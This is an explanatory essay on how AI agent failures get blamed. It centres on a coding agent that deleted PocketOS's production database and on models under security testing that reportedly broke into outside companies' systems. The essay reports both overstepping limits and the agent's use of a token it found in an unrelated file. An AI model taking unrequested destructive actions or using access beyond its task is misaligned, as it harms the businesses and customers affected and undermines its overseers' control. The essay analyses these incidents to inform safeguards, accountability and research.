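PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April, a coding agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a test copy of its live ("production") system. The agent was a product called Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, gives this sequence:

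1. The agent ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login details didn't match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume held by Railway, the company's cloud provider. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for an API token, which works like a password for software, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains.
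4. It sent Railway a single command to delete the volume, and Railway's system obeyed without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database, and the backups vanished with it.

The deletion took nine seconds. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that had no record of them. Crane restored a three-month-old copy of the database and helped the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway recovered the missing data that weekend, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane.

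Crane asked the agent to explain itself. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, had not checked, and should have asked first. Crane called this a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it matches the process that produced the command.

The agent also quoted a rule against running destructive git commands unless the user requested them. Git tracks changes to code, so deleting a storage volume isn't a git command, but whoever wrote the rule would surely have wanted it to cover the deletion.

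### Sorting the steps

| Step | Classification | Who could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| The login details didn't match | Probably a malfunction, and harmless by itself | PocketOS |
| The agent chose to delete a volume instead of asking | Machine decision | Anthropic, through training, or Cursor, by requiring approval |
| The agent used a token it had found elsewhere | Machine decision | Anthropic and Cursor, but also PocketOS, which stored the token within reach, and Railway, which gave it such wide powers |
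| The agent assumed that only staging data was at risk | Performance shortfall | Anthropic and Cursor, or Railway, by showing what the volume contained |
| Cursor's safeguards let the command through | Malfunction if Cursor had built them to catch such commands, and otherwise a gap in the design | Cursor |
| Railway deleted the volume immediately | Neither a malfunction nor a machine decision, since the system did what its documentation described | Railway |

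If the agent's explanation is right, the deletion was only partly like the delivery van's swerve. The agent chose a destructive act, but it didn't weigh the rental businesses' records against a working login, because it hadn't recognised that the records were at risk. In that respect, it was like the van that mistook a cyclist for a shadow. But the agent had time to stop and check, while the van had to act within seconds.

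The danger in the last row of the table would have existed without any AI. On 13 April, another Railway customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that they had deleted the wrong production volume with the same command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, because the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through the website's dashboard. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026) that the same period would apply to commands sent by software. One of these mistakes was a human's and the other a machine's, but the two cases can't show that Railway took the machine's more seriously, because Crane's post had also drawn more than 6.8 million views.

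The people involved emphasised different causes. Crane blamed Cursor and Railway, and put off discussing the model's responsibility. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that a "rogue customer AI" had used a token with full permissions, though Cooper also admitted that the command had lacked delayed deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* noted that neither Cursor nor Anthropic had made a comparable statement by then.

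Crane and Railway also disagree about the token. Crane wrote that no Railway token could be restricted. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating a token didn't make clear which one to pick. If so, PocketOS could have chosen a safer token, but Railway had made the dangerous one the easiest to create.

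### When models under test broke into other companies

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that models undergoing security tests had gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. Meta reported a similar case. The companies, journalists and lawyers described these intrusions in very different terms.

OpenAI (2026) called its case an "unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien (2026) reported that the company had "blamed rogue AI models", though its statement didn't use the word "rogue". They also noted that people at OpenAI had turned off some safeguards for the test.

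Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described its cases as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that surrounds a model during a test, and an alignment failure occurs when the model itself behaves in ways its makers don't want. Anthropic conceded that the distinction isn't perfectly sharp. Meta said that a contractor's misconfiguration had given its model internet access, according to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), attributed Anthropic's cases to a malfunction, though the entry isn't the OECD's official view.

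Lawyers have focused more on the people in charge. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) calls an agent "rogue" if it exceeds its authority while pursuing a legitimate goal, even without malice. The law firm thinks prosecutors could more easily prove the intent that US hacking law requires if a company had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls, knowingly granted excessive permissions, or deliberately avoided finding out how its agents got their results (which courts call wilful blindness). In Britain, the law firm Mishcon de Reya has asked whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can do such harm should be an offence.

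In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, the law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI's account turned a failure of its own controls into an advertisement for powerful models. Klonick doesn't suggest that the company staged the intrusion, but worries that lawmakers will respond to the wrong problem. A day after OpenAI's disclosure, two members of Congress proposed requiring large AI companies to be able to shut their models down, with penalties of up to $20 million a day. Klonick would prefer mandatory incident reports, independent audits of how companies contain their models, and liability for harm to outsiders.

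This criticism is persuasive about the remedies, but the models' behaviour matters too. Better containment protects outsiders only where somebody has installed it, and the same model may later run in thousands of places with weaker controls. A company that investigates only its containment could miss this risk.

### Technical errors and human errors

Companies have a reason to prefer some descriptions to others. Situational Crisis Communication Theory, developed by the communication scholar Timothy Coombs, builds on Weiner's work on how people explain bad events. It predicts that a company's reputation will suffer more the more responsible people think it was. Coombs groups crises into three clusters:

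| Cluster | Examples | Responsibility that people assign to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | Natural disaster, product tampering, workplace violence | Very weak |
| Accidental | Accident or harmful product caused by a technical error | Minimal |
| Intentional | Accident or harmful product caused by human error, or deliberate misconduct | Very strong |

A hidden flaw in a brake hose would belong in the accidental cluster, while a mechanic's skipped inspection would belong in the intentional one, even if the mechanic meant no harm. If a company has a history of similar crises or of treating people badly, an accident can threaten its reputation as much as an intentional crisis would. According to the theory, a company would therefore gain less from calling its second or third accident a glitch.

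The research behind the theory compares kinds of corporate crisis, and none of its categories obviously covers a machine's decision. "Glitch" clearly suggests a technical error, but "rogue agent" could be heard in two ways. It could imply misconduct by something the company was supposed to control, or it could make the company look like a victim of its own software, as it might be of a violent employee. If people hear it the second way, both terms reduce the blame on the company, although "glitch" describes a malfunction and "rogue agent" describes a choice.

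Prahl and Goh (2021) reviewed 23 AI failures, how the companies responded and how the media covered them. Several familiar crisis strategies seemed to work, while others tended to fail. They also saw a newer strategy emerging, in which companies take advantage of uncertainty about who is accountable for AI. Because they reviewed cases and didn't run an experiment, they can't establish that the companies' wording caused milder coverage. *When Algorithms Fail* (2021) proposes that consumers react less negatively to a brand after an algorithm's error than after a human's, again comparing machines with humans.

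No experiment described here tests whether people judge the same harm differently when it is attributed to a "glitch" rather than a "rogue agent." Researchers could test this by showing readers accounts of the PocketOS deletion that differ only in that phrase and asking how much they blame each company.

### The deployment choice behind both terms

People who heard that a glitch deleted the PocketOS database would expect a programmer to find the bug, while people who heard that a rogue agent did it would want a better-behaved model. Neither explanation would give them a reason to ask why a token for managing web domains could delete production data, or why it was in a file the agent could read.

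*The accountability vacuum* (Medsker and Virmani, 2026) traces part of the problem to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for a system that works without a prompt at each step, whereas philosophers who follow Kant use it for the capacity to govern oneself by moral principles. Someone who blames an accident on a system's autonomy can slip from the engineers' meaning to the philosophers', and so draw attention away from the people who set the system's permissions. Brinsa makes the point about PocketOS by noting that the agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded the access it had been given.

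The agent's decision matters as well as its access. An employee who finds a master key in a drawer and uses it to empty a storeroom has done something wrong, even if the manager should have locked the drawer. The agent's decision is also informative because other copies of the same model may look for similar access at other companies. Investigators should therefore ask why the model chose deletion as well as why it was able to delete anything.

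### Actions that nobody requested

Developers now publish rules on such choices. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, holds uninstructed actions to a higher standard than instructed ones. It gives the example of a financial adviser, who is more culpable for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions. It also calls for special caution before destructive actions, when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. In 2025, OpenAI added rules for agents to its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models. These rules require a model to stay within the scope its user has agreed to and to limit side effects, especially ones that are hard to reverse.

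The PocketOS agent ran on a Claude model, so under Anthropic's rules it should have asked before deleting anything. It didn't ask, so publishing a rule doesn't guarantee that a model will follow it.

The best argument for the stricter standard is that an instruction gives at least one person a chance to consider the act and refuse. When an agent acts unprompted, the person affected by a bad idea may learn of it only after the agent has acted. Public opinion also seems to support the stricter standard, since Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed an AI much more for choosing to hack a bank than for doing so on request. Asking for permission first is also usually a small inconvenience compared with losing a database.

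But the distinction is not clear-cut, because every instruction leaves something out. A user who asks an agent to repair a login page expects it to edit files that the request didn't mention. Suppose an agent takes 200 such steps a day and its user needs two minutes to answer each question. Answering questions about every step would take the user six hours and 40 minutes, and the user might as well do the work alone, whereas answering questions about only the two steps that could destroy something would take four minutes.

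Someone who thinks only the harm should count could object that a deleted database is just as lost whether or not anyone asked for the deletion. They could still accept the stricter standard as a precaution if it prevents more harm than it causes through delay and unfinished work. By that reasoning, the standard should be strict only for irreversible steps.

However, the agent can't be the only judge of which steps are irreversible. The PocketOS agent apparently treated the data it was deleting as test data, so a rule requiring it to ask before doing serious damage might not have stopped it. A check outside the model also has to detect dangerous commands.

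### What a deployer can do

A deployer can start by limiting what its agent is able to do. According to Abdelwahab, a Railway account token reaches everything in the customer's account, while a project token can be restricted to one environment of one project. PocketOS had an account token. A token restricted to the staging environment should have made the command fail, whatever the agent believed about the volume. Making tokens expire quickly and keeping them out of ordinary files would reduce the danger further.

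Reversible actions give people time to correct a mistake that permissions didn't prevent. Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions does this, as long as somebody notices the mistake in time. Backups help only if the agent can't delete them along with the original. Some actions can't be undone, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, so they need a check beforehand.

That check should involve a person only when the stakes are high, for the reasons behind the deferral rule, and the agent must not be able to complete it alone. Crane suggests requiring someone to type the volume's name or approve the deletion by text message or email. An agent could type the name as easily as a person, so a message to a phone the agent can't access would be harder to bypass. The message should state what will be deleted and whether it belongs to the live system, because a person asked only to approve "volume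 deletion" could make the same wrong guess as the agent.

Deployers should also keep records. Alston & Bird recommend preserving an agent's permissions, prompts, approvals and tool use. These records could show what the company intended and which risks it knew about. The agent can record its reason for each risky step before taking it. That reason may be incomplete or wrong, but it is more useful than an explanation written after a disaster. For example, a reviewer who reads "deleting the staging volume" next to a production volume's identifier could spot the error.

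Finally, somebody has to answer for each part of an agent's setup. Brinsa distinguishes the developer, who designs the system and its default behaviour, the deployer, who supplies access, and the user, who makes the request. In Brinsa's example, a user wants a draft reply to a complaint, the deployer has connected the agent to customer records and email, and the developer has set it to send messages without confirmation. If the agent sends private information to the wrong person, the user's request has little to do with the error. The companies can agree in advance who controls each setting, and the deployer can name one employee who is responsible for the agent and can cut off its access immediately. Alston & Bird also advise companies to rehearse for an agent that exceeds its authority, which would show whether that employee knows which access tokens to revoke.
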